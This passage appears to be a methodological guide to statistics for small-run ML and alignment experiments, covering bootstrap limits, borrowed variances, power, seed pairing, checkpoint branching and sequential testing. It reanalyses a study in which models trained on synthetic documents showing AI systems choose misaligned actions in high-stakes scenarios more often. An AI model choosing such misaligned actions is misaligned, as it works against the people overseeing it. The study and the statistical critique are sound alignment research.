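Resampling three scores with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws, including one that repeats the lowest score three times and one that repeats the highest. Each of these has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a simple 95% bootstrap interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens 25% of the time for any symmetric continuous distribution. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time, and more resampling doesn't help.

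*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, likewise found that bootstrap intervals often failed to contain the true value with few seeds. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 samples.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, November 2025) proposes a protocol that combines the bootstrap with a permutation test. The researcher trains a baseline and a modified model with each of three seeds and takes the difference within each pair. The improvement counts as significant only if a bootstrap interval adjusted for bias and skewness lies entirely above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

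Du tried the protocol on two image datasets and one set of news headlines, testing changes to training such as softened labels. The average gains in the six comparisons ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 points. Five of the bootstrap intervals excluded zero, but the sign-flip p-values were between 0.24 and 0.50, so none of the gains counted as significant under the protocol. Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for the two comparisons on news headlines.

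Du describes this caution as a guardrail against overclaiming, but the protocol could not have found a significant difference with three pairs, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. The reported 0.24 is slightly lower because the protocol draws the signs at random. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the smallest possible p-value from five pairs is 0.0625, which is still above 0.05, so at least six are needed.

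The study also can't show whether Welch's two significant results were false positives. Its no-change comparisons used identical baselines and gave differences of exactly zero, so they contained no variation between runs. Comparing baselines trained with different seeds would have measured how often each test produces a false positive.

A paired t test on the same three differences could have reached significance if their mean were at least 2.5 times their standard deviation. The test assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

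### Borrowing a standard deviation

Most of the difficulty with two or three runs comes from estimating the spread, so a researcher can gain a lot by taking it partly or wholly from other runs. The t test then becomes

t = gap / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two arms and s is the borrowed standard deviation. The degrees of freedom are those of the borrowed estimate. This makes it possible to test even a study with one run per arm. A significant result takes a gap of 6.1s if s comes from three earlier runs, 3.9s if it comes from five and 3.2s if it comes from ten. If the researcher somehow knew the standard deviation exactly, 2.8 times that value would be enough.

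The safest source for an estimate of run-to-run spread is the other arms of the same study, because they share its code, hardware and test. With four arms of three runs each, the pooled estimate has 8 degrees of freedom instead of the 4 from any two arms. If all the arms have the same spread, the difference between two arm means needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level falls from 2.3s to 1.9s, where s is the estimated standard deviation.

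Gene-expression studies developed a compromise between an arm's own spread and a borrowed one. They often test thousands of genes with only a few samples each, so some genes appear highly consistent by luck and produce enormous t values. The solution from Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, was to replace each gene's variance with a weighted average:

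moderated variance = (d₀ × s₀² + d × s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, with d degrees of freedom. The borrowed variance s₀² counts as if it came from d₀ further degrees of freedom. Using the moderated standard deviation in the t statistic gives the moderated t statistic, which has d₀ + d degrees of freedom. With d₀ = 0 this is the ordinary t test, and as d₀ approaches infinity it relies entirely on the borrowed variance.

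Researchers can estimate both s₀ and d₀ from the data in a gene study. The estimate of d₀ is small when the gene variances differ widely, and large when they differ by little more than sampling error, in which case every gene gets nearly the same variance. The standard software for this, limma, also has a robust option that avoids pulling unusually large variances too far down (*limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*), a protection that an arm with a failed run would also need.

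The gain in power can be large. Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026), in *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, studied the case where real effects are rare but large. As the number of genes grows, ordinary t tests corrected for multiple comparisons lose all their power, while their moderated tests match the best possible procedure if Smyth's model holds. These tests also control false discoveries when that model is wrong, as long as the genes are independent, by flipping the signs of the data and pooling the results across all the genes.

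An alignment lab has nothing equivalent to thousands of genes. It may have thousands of test questions, but one unlucky run can change the answers to many of them at once. With repeated runs from only a few pipelines, the lab can't estimate d₀ reliably and has to choose it.

### A worked example

Suppose three baseline runs show misalignment rates of 30.0%, 30.6% and 31.2%, and one treated run shows 26.6%. The treated run is 4 points below the baseline mean, and the baselines' standard deviation is 0.6 points. The ordinary t-test gives t = 4 / (0.6 × 1.155) = 5.8 on 2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.029.

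The researcher may reasonably doubt that the pipeline is so stable. If five runs of a similar pipeline had a standard deviation of 2 points, then s₀ = 2 and d₀ = 4.

moderated variance = (4 × 2² + 2 × 0.6²) / (4 + 2) = 2.79

The moderated standard deviation is 1.67 points, t falls to 2.1 on 6 degrees of freedom, and p rises to 0.083. Other borrowed values give very different answers:

| Borrowed standard deviation (d₀ = 4) | Moderated standard deviation | Two-sided p-value |
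|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.029 |
| 1 point | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| 2 points | 1.67 | 0.083 |
| 4 points | 3.28 | 0.33 |

Borrowing a spread of 1 point makes the result more significant, even though it raises the estimated spread, because the four added degrees of freedom lower the p-value more than the larger spread raises it. The result stops being significant when the borrowed spread reaches about 1.7 points. A researcher who chose the source after seeing the treated score could get almost any answer, so the source has to be fixed in advance.

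Smyth's borrowed variance can also be read as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution describing what the researcher believed about the variance before seeing the data. Ling and colleagues call such tests "partially Bayes" because they use a prior for the variance but not for the effect.

Rittmo and McIntosh describe a Bayesian version of the test of one case against n controls. It repeatedly draws a plausible mean and standard deviation, calculates how extreme the case would be under each draw, and averages the results. With an uninformative prior, the answer matches that of the ordinary formula. The method therefore helps with two or three runs only if the prior contains real knowledge about the spread, and the answer is only as reliable as that knowledge.

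When no source is clearly right, the researcher can show how the conclusion depends on the choice. Barnard took this approach in 1984 to a related problem, in which the unknown was the ratio of the two arms' variances. According to Ling and colleagues, he doubted that any test could completely avoid depending on this ratio and proposed calculating the p-value at several plausible ratios. For a study with one run per arm, the most useful value to report is the break-even standard deviation, which is the run-to-run standard deviation above which the result is no longer significant.

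### Four models trained once each

The experiment by Tice and colleagues suits this calculation because its effects range from very large to small and each arm has only one run. They tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data by comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion.

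The baseline model used unfiltered web text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI. The other two models used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems choose either the aligned or the misaligned action in high-stakes situations.

The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, the synthetic documents described similar scenarios. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

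| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |

The error bars are standard errors over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders). Most are 1 or 2 points, and they do not include the variation between runs.

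Tice and colleagues acknowledge that ["resource constraints prevent experiments across multiple random seeds"]. They say they responded by varying the prompts and reporting scores at checkpoints throughout midtraining, but neither involves a new training run. They also kept the models small so that they could test more kinds of training data.

### The break-even standard deviation

With one run per arm, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 times the run-to-run standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore has a break-even value of

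break-even standard deviation = gap / (1.96 × √2) = gap / 2.77

This calculation treats the standard deviation as known. If the researcher estimates it from a few earlier runs, a larger t value replaces 1.96, so the estimated standard deviation has to be smaller for the result to stay significant.

| Change on article questions | Gap | Break-even, if known exactly | If estimated from five runs | If estimated from three runs |
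|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding aligned documents (45% to 9%) | 35.5 points | 12.8 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Filtering out text about AI (45% to 31%) | 13.8 points | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Adding misaligned documents (45% to 51%) | 6.1 points | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The drop from 45% to 9% would be statistically significant for any run-to-run standard deviation below about 13 points. That threshold is about three times the spread of roughly 4 points found in some fine-tuning studies. A broken run is also unlikely to explain the 9% rate, because a model guessing between the two options would score about 50%.

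The baseline is the less reliable side of this comparison. Its 45% is close to chance, and it favoured answers based on their position more than the other models did, which pulls its average over both orders towards 50%. Its pretraining also came from an earlier project, so a difference in set-up could affect all three gaps. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the baseline, because the model trained on aligned documents scored 41.6 points below the one trained on misaligned documents, and the break-even value for that gap is 15 points.

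Tice and colleagues also added aligned documents to the filtered text, which lowered the rate from 30.9% to 4.2%. The average of that drop and the one on unfiltered text is 31.1 points, based on two runs with aligned documents and two without. The standard error of this average equals one run-to-run standard deviation, so the break-even value rises to 16 points.

These four runs can also give a rough estimate of the noise. If the documents had the same true effect on both kinds of text, the two drops of 35.5 and 26.7 points would differ only by chance. Their difference of 8.8 points implies a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.4 points. With only one degree of freedom, this estimate is too uncertain for a test, and the p-value for the average effect would be 0.09. The assumption of equal effects is also doubtful, because the filtered model had less room to improve.

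There is therefore strong evidence that aligned documents lower the score on this test, and the effect extends to the textbook questions, which cover scenarios without matching documents. The effect also persisted after all the models went through the same instruction and preference training. When a prompt then asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The break-even value for that gap is 9 points.

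The benefit of filtering is much less certain. Its break-even standard deviation, 5 points, is close to those found in other alignment studies. If the true standard deviation were 2, 4 or 8 points, the p-value would be about 0.000001, 0.015 or 0.22. A researcher who considered those three standard deviations equally likely would get an average p-value of 0.08, nearly all of it from the 8-point case. The drop on the textbook questions is larger, at 17.9 points, but it was measured on the same two models, so any accident of training could have affected both results.

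The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence. It is 2.7 standard errors, which is significant only if the error over prompts is all that counts. A run-to-run standard deviation of just over 2 points would make it insignificant, as would one of about 1.5 points if the prompt errors in the two models are independent. There was almost no rise on the textbook questions. After instruction and preference training, the model given misaligned documents was less misaligned than the baseline, at 27% against 35% without a special system prompt.

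Models that saw misaligned documents only late in training provide better evidence that the documents do harm. Adding the documents during midtraining raised the rate on article questions to 67.2%, and adding them in a short extra stage afterward raised it to 73.5%. The break-even values are 8 and 10 points. These models also shared the baseline's pretraining, so much of the random variation from that stage should cancel out of the comparison. The same extra stage with aligned documents lowered the rate to 0.9%, so extra training alone cannot explain the rise.

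### The appeal to stability across seeds

Tice and colleagues justify single runs by citing research that found language model training "surprisingly stable across seeds". The largest models in *PolyPythias*, one of their two sources, were about a seventeenth the size of theirs, and its gender-bias scores were much less stable than its accuracy scores. *PolyPythias* is therefore weak evidence that a larger model's misalignment rate would be stable to within 2 points.

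Tice and colleagues are more cautious about seeds when they discuss capabilities. Models with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests, and they suggest that reshuffling the training data may have contributed. They add that the cost of pretraining limited how well they could measure natural variation between seeds. If a new data order could lower an average over seven tests by a few points, it could also move a single misalignment score by 6.

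An unexplained result during midtraining is another reason for doubt. The model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious error in the set-up. Repeating midtraining from the same checkpoint would show whether the drop happened by chance, but not how much results vary between pretraining runs.

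## Dividing a compute budget between arms, runs and test items

A lab planning a study can spend its compute on more arms, more runs per arm or more test items per run. That choice determines which effects the study is likely to detect, so the lab should make it before training starts.

### How many runs an effect needs

For two arms of n runs each, the standard formula is

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

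where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs and Δ is the effect the researcher wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 90% power z₂ is 1.28, and for 80% it is 0.84.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied this formula to its own results, using the 4.4-point standard deviation from its three repeated runs. Its largest effect was 6.3 points:

n = 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2

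That means 11 runs per arm for the 6.3-point effect. An effect of 3.2 points needs 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the runs. Both numbers exceed the compute budget. They also depend heavily on σ, which is poorly estimated from three runs. Its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 28 points, so the 6.3-point effect could need anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm.

The formula assumes a known σ, but a t test uses an estimate. With ten or more runs per arm, adding one run to each arm corrects for this, which gives 12 and 41 runs per arm in the two examples. Smaller studies need a larger correction. The table gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%.

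| Runs per arm | By the formula | By a t test | By a t test, if σ = 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8σ | 5.7σ | 25 points |
| 3 | 2.3σ | 3.1σ | 14 points |
| 4 | 2.0σ | 2.4σ | 10 points |
| 5 | 1.8σ | 2.0σ | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 1.3σ | 1.3σ | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 0.91σ | 4.0 points |

A permutation test needs a further correction because the number of runs limits how small its p-value can be. A two-sided test can't be significant with three runs per arm, and with four it needs an effect of nearly 3σ, instead of 2.4σ, for 80% power.

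The minimum detectable effect depends on the unit of analysis as well as the formula. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which studies how to reward individual steps of a longer task, calculates a minimum detectable effect of 11.8 points for comparing two models on 128 test tasks, and 7.0 points when three seeds' tasks are treated as one large sample. With the three pairs of training runs as the sample, the figures for its six comparisons range from 7.8 to 36.4 points. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by six, to allow for the six comparisons, raises them to between 19 and 90 points.

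*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommended 29 runs per arm, which is enough for 95% power when a run of the new method beats a run of the old one 75% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, that 75% win rate corresponds to an effect of about 0.95σ, or 4.2 points in the Greek example.

### Power when some runs fail

These formulas assume normally distributed scores, so they can mislead when runs occasionally fail. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision networks on the scenes that were hardest for the networks, then searched for each network's worst error. On one task, estimating the angles of a surface, four of the five runs had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, and the fifth had 44. Three of the four comparisons with other training methods were not significant, with p-values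 of 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. A replication with fifteen seeds gave the same average error, 27 degrees, but p-values of at most 0.002.

Nugent and Deng estimated the original test's power by simulating 4,000 studies. They resampled the five original runs of each method, scaled the scores so that the other method's errors were 1.5 times as large, and applied the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the runs. The power was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen.

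Counting failures gives almost the same figures. Suppose every successful run beats all the runs of the other method and every failed run loses to all of them. With five runs per arm, a single failure raises the two-sided p-value from 0.0079 to 0.15, so the result is significant only if no run fails. With ten runs per arm, the result stays significant with up to two failures, and with fifteen, up to four.

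| Runs per arm | Failures tolerated | Power if 20% of runs fail | Power if 13% of runs fail | Power in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 33% | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 68% | 86% | 69% |
| 15 | 4 | 84% | 96% | 84% |

The simulation used a failure rate of 20% because one of the five original runs had failed. In the replication, two of fifteen runs failed (13%), so the original power may have been closer to a half. At either failure rate, improving the successful runs would not have raised the power. A researcher with a pipeline like this should plan around the failure rate, since the standard deviation is of little use.

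### Test items per run

More test items reduce evaluation noise, but they use compute that could pay for more runs. Let c_run be the cost of training one model and c_item the cost of scoring it on one item. An arm with n runs and m items per run then has

cost = n × (c_run + m × c_item)

variance of the mean = (σ_run² + σ_item² / m) / n

The best m makes the product of the two as small as possible. In that product n cancels, and only two terms depend on m: σ_run² × c_item × m, which rises with m, and σ_item² × c_run / m, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

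m = √((c_run / c_item) × (σ_item² / σ_run²))

With the earlier item variance of 2,100, for a misalignment rate near 30%, a σ_run of 4.4 points, and a training run that uses as much compute as scoring 100,000 items, the best m is about 3,300. Scoring then adds 3% to the compute for each run. Using half or twice as many items raises the compute needed for a given precision by about 1.5%, and using ten times too many or too few raises it by 25%.

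For a pretraining run of 20,000 chip-hours, like those of Tice and colleagues, and test items that take one chip-second each, the formula gives 88,000 items. Few alignment tests have that many items, so the researcher should use every item available.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these variances in a small reinforcement learning experiment. Agents with and without a memory learned to find a ball in a grid world, with 30 seeds each, and every run was scored on the same 64 maps. Detecting a 5-point gap in success with 80% power would take 43 seeds per arm if each run is scored once, and 36 if it is scored three times. Evaluating every saved checkpoint again took about a minute per run, so the two designs would take nearly the same time, about eight hours. Rescoring only the final checkpoints would have taken much less time and made the second design faster.

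Other measures called for a different division of the budget. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run ever "acquired" the task, meaning that it passed a success threshold twice in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this result, and replaying the same checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation and 46 with three. Detecting a 10-point difference in average success would take only 11, so a study with few runs should avoid converting scores to pass or fail.

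The number of test items also limits how precise a claim about new items can be. Measuring the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only these 64 maps, but 178 if it covers new maps of the same kind. Adding maps would take far less compute than training 157 more pairs of agents.

### One baseline for several treated arms

When k treated arms share one baseline, every comparison uses the baseline runs, so the baseline should have more of them. With n₀ baseline runs and n runs in each treated arm, each comparison has a variance of

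σ² × (1/n₀ + 1/n)

One more baseline run reduces this by about σ²/n₀². One more run in every treated arm reduces it by about σ²/n², but costs k runs. The budget is best spent when both options give the same reduction per run:

1/n₀² = 1/(k × n²), so n₀ = √k × n

With four treated arms, the baseline should get about twice as many runs as each of them. The next table applies the rule to budgets of ten and forty runs, with each arm's share rounded to whole runs and σ = 4.4 points. The minimum detectable effects are for 80% power and a t test that pools the variance across all arms, without correction for multiple comparisons.

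| Total runs | Treated arms | Baseline runs | Runs per treated arm | Standard error of each comparison | Minimum detectable effect | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 points | 8.9 points | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 points | 11 points | 0.029 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 points | 15 points | 0.33 |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | below 0.0001 |
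| 40 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 2.1 points | 6.0 points | below 0.0001 |
| 40 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 2.8 points | 8.2 points | 0.0018 |

Ten runs are enough for only one comparison, and only if the expected effect is large. Testing four interventions with ten runs would miss most effects under 15 points. Forty runs can test four interventions with a better chance of detecting an effect than ten runs give for one.

The √k rule reduces the standard error only slightly. When forty runs are divided among a baseline and four treated arms, the standard error is 2.1 points under the rule and 2.2 under an equal division. With nine treated arms, it is 2.8 under the rule and 3.1 under an equal division. The rule also assumes that every run uses the same amount of compute. If a treated run uses four times as much compute as a baseline run in a two-arm study, the baseline should get twice as many runs as the treated arm.

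If two interventions can be combined, training all four combinations (neither, each alone, and both) is more efficient than studying each intervention separately. With ten runs per combination, each intervention is present in twenty runs and absent from twenty. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as if each intervention had its own forty-run study. This works if the effects roughly add up. The same runs can be used to check that, but less precisely, since the difference between an intervention's effect with and without the other has a standard error of 2.8 points.

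### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can also reduce the noise by training a baseline run and a treated run with the same seed and data order. Random variation that affects both runs equally then cancels out of the difference between them. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, n pairs give

variance of the mean difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.5, pairing is worth as much as doubling the number of runs. With ρ = 0 it leaves the variance unchanged.

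Even then, a paired t test has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one, n − 1 instead of 2n − 2, because it estimates the spread from n differences. To make up for this at 80% power, the correlation ρ has to be at least 0.56 with three pairs, 0.28 with five and 0.12 with ten. Bouthillier and colleagues advise, "In doubt, it is better to pair." This is sound for the 29 runs they recommend, but not for three. They also overstate the benefit of pairing, because they add the standard deviations of the two arms instead of the variances.

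The strongest correlations come from a simulated economy. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a government to set taxes, with and without the option of a basic income, on 22 shared seeds. Paired outcomes had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality from about ±0.057 to about ±0.012. Sharma suggests that each seed leads training towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income rarely changes which one.

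Reveron-Fonseca's agents showed almost no such correlation. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across the 30 seeds, so if the runs were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The published interval for the average gap implies a standard deviation of about 12.2, so the estimate of ρ is close to zero, although with 30 seeds the true value could be as high as about 0.35.

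Results from image classifiers suggest that a shared data order contributes little. When Jordan varied only the initial weights over 4,000 runs, keeping the data order and augmentation fixed, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.158 points. With everything varied it was 0.160, so the fixed choices accounted for about 2% of the variance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports figures that imply about 14% for data order in language models, though this is a rough estimate. The same-seed copies that Chang and colleagues retrained also suggest that the contribution is small.

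Du expects a positive correlation because both models do better on easy data splits. That reason doesn't apply when every pair uses the same training data and the same test set, as in Du's own experiments.

Two runs with the same seed don't necessarily make the same random choices. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two networks of different sizes. Initializing the larger one uses more random numbers, so later random choices differ between the runs, including where the agents start. Using a separate random generator for each part of the pipeline prevents this. In language model training, adding documents to a dataset can change the whole shuffle, so the researcher also has to fix the positions of the documents that both arms share.

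*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) tested a more thorough form of pairing in a simulation of births and maternal deaths. Correlations were higher when each random number was tied to a particular event than when all of them came from one seeded generator. They were also higher when the simulated treatment reached 10% of patients than when it reached 90%. Pairing should likewise work best for interventions that change little about training.

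ρ is difficult to measure in a small study. If five pairs show a correlation of zero, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.88 to 0.88. The researcher therefore has to choose between a paired and an unpaired test in advance, using earlier runs of the same pipeline if there are any. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), a study of fine-tuning across several data holders, chose five paired seeds and a paired t test before running its main experiment, and acknowledges that a rank test on five pairs could not have given a p-value below 0.0625.

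### Branching from one checkpoint

Jordan also found that the later he disturbed a training run, the more its predictions agreed with those of an undisturbed run from the same seed. If an intervention affects only the last stage of training, it makes sense for the baseline and treated runs to share the earlier stages. The researcher trains one model up to the last stage, saves a checkpoint and starts several runs of each kind from it, each with new random choices.

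Sharing one pretraining run among many midtraining branches can save a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion, so a midtraining branch uses one eleventh of the compute of a full run. Ten full runs use as much compute as one pretraining run followed by 100 branches.

The drawback is that the effect of the intervention may depend on the checkpoint. The variance formula for several pipelines therefore applies here too, with checkpoints in place of pipelines and branches in place of runs. Let τ be the standard deviation of the effect between checkpoints, and σ_b the standard deviation between the branches of one arm. The best number of branches per arm, n, then follows from the same argument as the best number of test items:

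n = (σ_b / τ) × √(cost of pretraining / cost of a branch)

Suppose σ_b is 3 points, τ is 2 points, and differences between pretraining runs shift all the branches of a checkpoint with a standard deviation of 3 points. The formula then gives 4.7, or about five branches per arm.

| Design | Cost in full runs | Standard error for a new pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full runs, five per arm | 10 | 2.8 points |
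| One checkpoint, 50 branches per arm | 10 | 2.1 points |
| Five checkpoints, five branches per arm from each | 9.1 | 1.2 points |

With a single checkpoint, the researcher would calculate a standard error of only 0.6 points, because branches from one checkpoint contain no information about τ. That standard error is correct for testing whether the intervention changes models trained from this checkpoint, but it is less than a third of the true standard error for a claim about other pretrained models.

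The test has to match the claim. Shuffling branch labels within each checkpoint can give a very low p-value, but it only tests whether the intervention has any effect on these checkpoints. To generalise to new checkpoints, the researcher has to treat each checkpoint's average effect as one observation. A two-sided sign-flip test then needs at least six checkpoints to reach a p-value below 0.05.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much precision researchers lose by holding something fixed. They tuned the hyperparameters once and reused them in every run. If ρ is the correlation that this creates between runs, the variance of the average over k runs is

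σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × σ²

Adding runs can't reduce this variance below ρσ². When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs were worth at most about two fully independent ones. When the data and other random choices varied too, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task, and took 1/51 of the compute that independent tuning would have taken. The BERT runs all started from the same released model, so even the most thorough estimates leave out the variation from pretraining.

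### Pilots on small models

Branching doesn't help when the intervention begins early in pretraining. The usual way to save compute then is to test the intervention on smaller models. A model with 3.1 billion parameters takes about 74 times as much compute as one with 360 million if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as it did in the main comparison in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

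Hu and colleagues required the rows of weight matrices to be at right angles to one another in blocks of 32. This raised the loss by 0.0052 in models with 360 million parameters, 0.0019 at 1.3 billion and 0.0008 at 3.1 billion. A pilot on the smallest model would have given the right direction but overstated the effect in the larger ones. If the run-to-run spread stayed the same, detecting the effect in the largest model would take about 42 times as many runs as in the smallest. A different version of the constraint slightly improved the smallest model, and that gain faded as the models grew.

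Pilots can also be too short. Hu and colleagues re-examined POET, a published training method that had beaten the standard optimizer AdamW by 0.031 in short runs. The gap fell to 0.009 when they stored the AdamW model's weights at higher precision, and AdamW did better than POET with longer training.

Some effects do carry over to larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, briefly trained models on artificial sequences of brackets before training them on the usual text. Averaged over four text mixtures, this raised benchmark scores by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, and the gain was still positive at 7 billion. Almost all of these results come from single runs, and the error bars show variation between checkpoints of the same run. The results make it unlikely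 that the gain disappears by 3 billion parameters, but they can't show whether it grows or shrinks with scale.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, because larger models learn what the intervention teaches without it, or because small models don't show the behaviour at all, as with emergent misalignment. Testing two or three small sizes can show whether the effect shrinks as models grow, before a researcher starts a large run.

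Even an imperfect pilot on a small model can be more informative than a few large runs. If effects differ between the small and the large model with a standard deviation of τ, a pilot with many runs predicts the large model's effect with an error of about τ. Comparing one baseline run with one treated run of the large model gives an error of √2 × 4.4 = 6.2 points. The pilot gives the better estimate whenever τ is below that, and probably uses less compute. However, the lab can estimate τ only from interventions it has tested at both sizes. A sensible division is to use small models to choose the intervention and find faults in the pipeline, and to keep enough compute for the large runs needed to test that intervention.

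### Reporting a null result

A study that finds no significant difference should report the largest effect its data still allow. This comes from the confidence interval:

difference between the arms ± t × standard error

The Greek study reports a gap of 0.5 points between selected and random training examples under the heading "Data selection does nothing". With one run per arm and a standard deviation of exactly 4.4 points, the 95% interval for that gap runs from −11.7 to +12.7 points. Selection could therefore have had a larger effect than any the study measured.

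*Phantom Gains* (2026) trained models on their own answers, using three seeds for each method, and two of the methods gave intervals of very different widths. When the models learned from the answers that most samples agreed on, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The average is almost zero, with an interval from about −9 to +9 points. With STaR, which keeps reasoning that leads to a correct answer, the changes were +5.6, +5.6 and +6.9 points, and the interval is roughly 4 to 8. Only the second interval is narrow enough to be useful, and both depend on a standard deviation estimated from three runs.

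A null result can be informative if the interval is narrow compared with an effect that matters. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) tested removing one component from the output of each attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. A placebo arm removed an arbitrary component instead. They trained small models with eight seeds in each of three arms, and each seed had the same initial weights and data order across arms. The whole experiment cost $15.58.

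The real change lowered the loss by 0.0029, with a p-value of 0.0023. The placebo raised it by 0.0011, which was not significant. A t interval for the placebo's effect runs from −0.0007 to +0.0028, so the placebo could have lowered the loss by at most about a quarter as much as the real change. The paper's interval is narrower because it comes from a bootstrap over only eight seeds. Basavaraj and Kumar also report a minimum detectable effect of 2.9 × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With eight pairs, the multiplier should be about 3.3, which raises the placebo's minimum detectable effect from 0.0021 to 0.0024.

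The minimum detectable effect is most useful for planning a study, and the interval is a better guide afterwards because it uses the observed difference. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which measured how stored memories change when they pass between language models, reports both for a null result on 172 test items. The observed difference was 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033, and the minimum detectable effect was also about 0.033. The paper concludes that it can't distinguish a small effect from none, and estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many items. Calculating the study's power for the observed effect would have added nothing, because that power depends only on the p-value. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

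*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) bases no claim on a difference smaller than its minimum detectable effect, about 0.03. It calculated that figure by adding the variance between two control seeds to the variation between test problems. This is better than ignoring the seeds, but two runs give such an uncertain estimate of the variance between seeds that the real threshold could be much higher.

To claim that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Reveron-Fonseca set that threshold at 15 points before testing whether memory explained the difference in success between an agent with a memory and one without. The memory-free agent was also smaller and, unlike the other, could not tell how much time had passed in an episode. A larger memory-free agent that received the time as an input trailed the agent with a memory by 3.3 points,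 with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0 over 20 paired seeds. This gap was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests), but the interval rules out an advantage of 15 points.

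## Adding runs as results come in

Every design so far fixes the number of runs before training starts. In practice, researchers often train a few runs, test the scores and train more if the result isn't significant yet. This can save compute, but each additional test increases the chance of a false positive, and an ordinary p-value isn't adjusted for that.

### Two more seeds per arm

Suppose a researcher expects the treated runs to score higher, trains three runs per arm and applies a one-sided Mann–Whitney test. The test compares each treated run with each baseline run and counts the pairs in which the baseline run scores higher. The result is significant only if there are no such pairs among the nine, which has a 5% chance if the intervention does nothing. If the result isn't significant, the researcher trains two more runs per arm and tests all ten. The result is now significant if the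 baseline run scores higher in at most four of the 25 pairs, which happens in 12 of the 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as treated, or 4.8%.

Each test is valid alone, but the researcher will report an effect if either is significant. Working through the 12 labellings, and every choice of which three runs per arm came first, shows that the second test adds 2.75 percentage points of false positives, bringing the total false positive rate to 7.75%.

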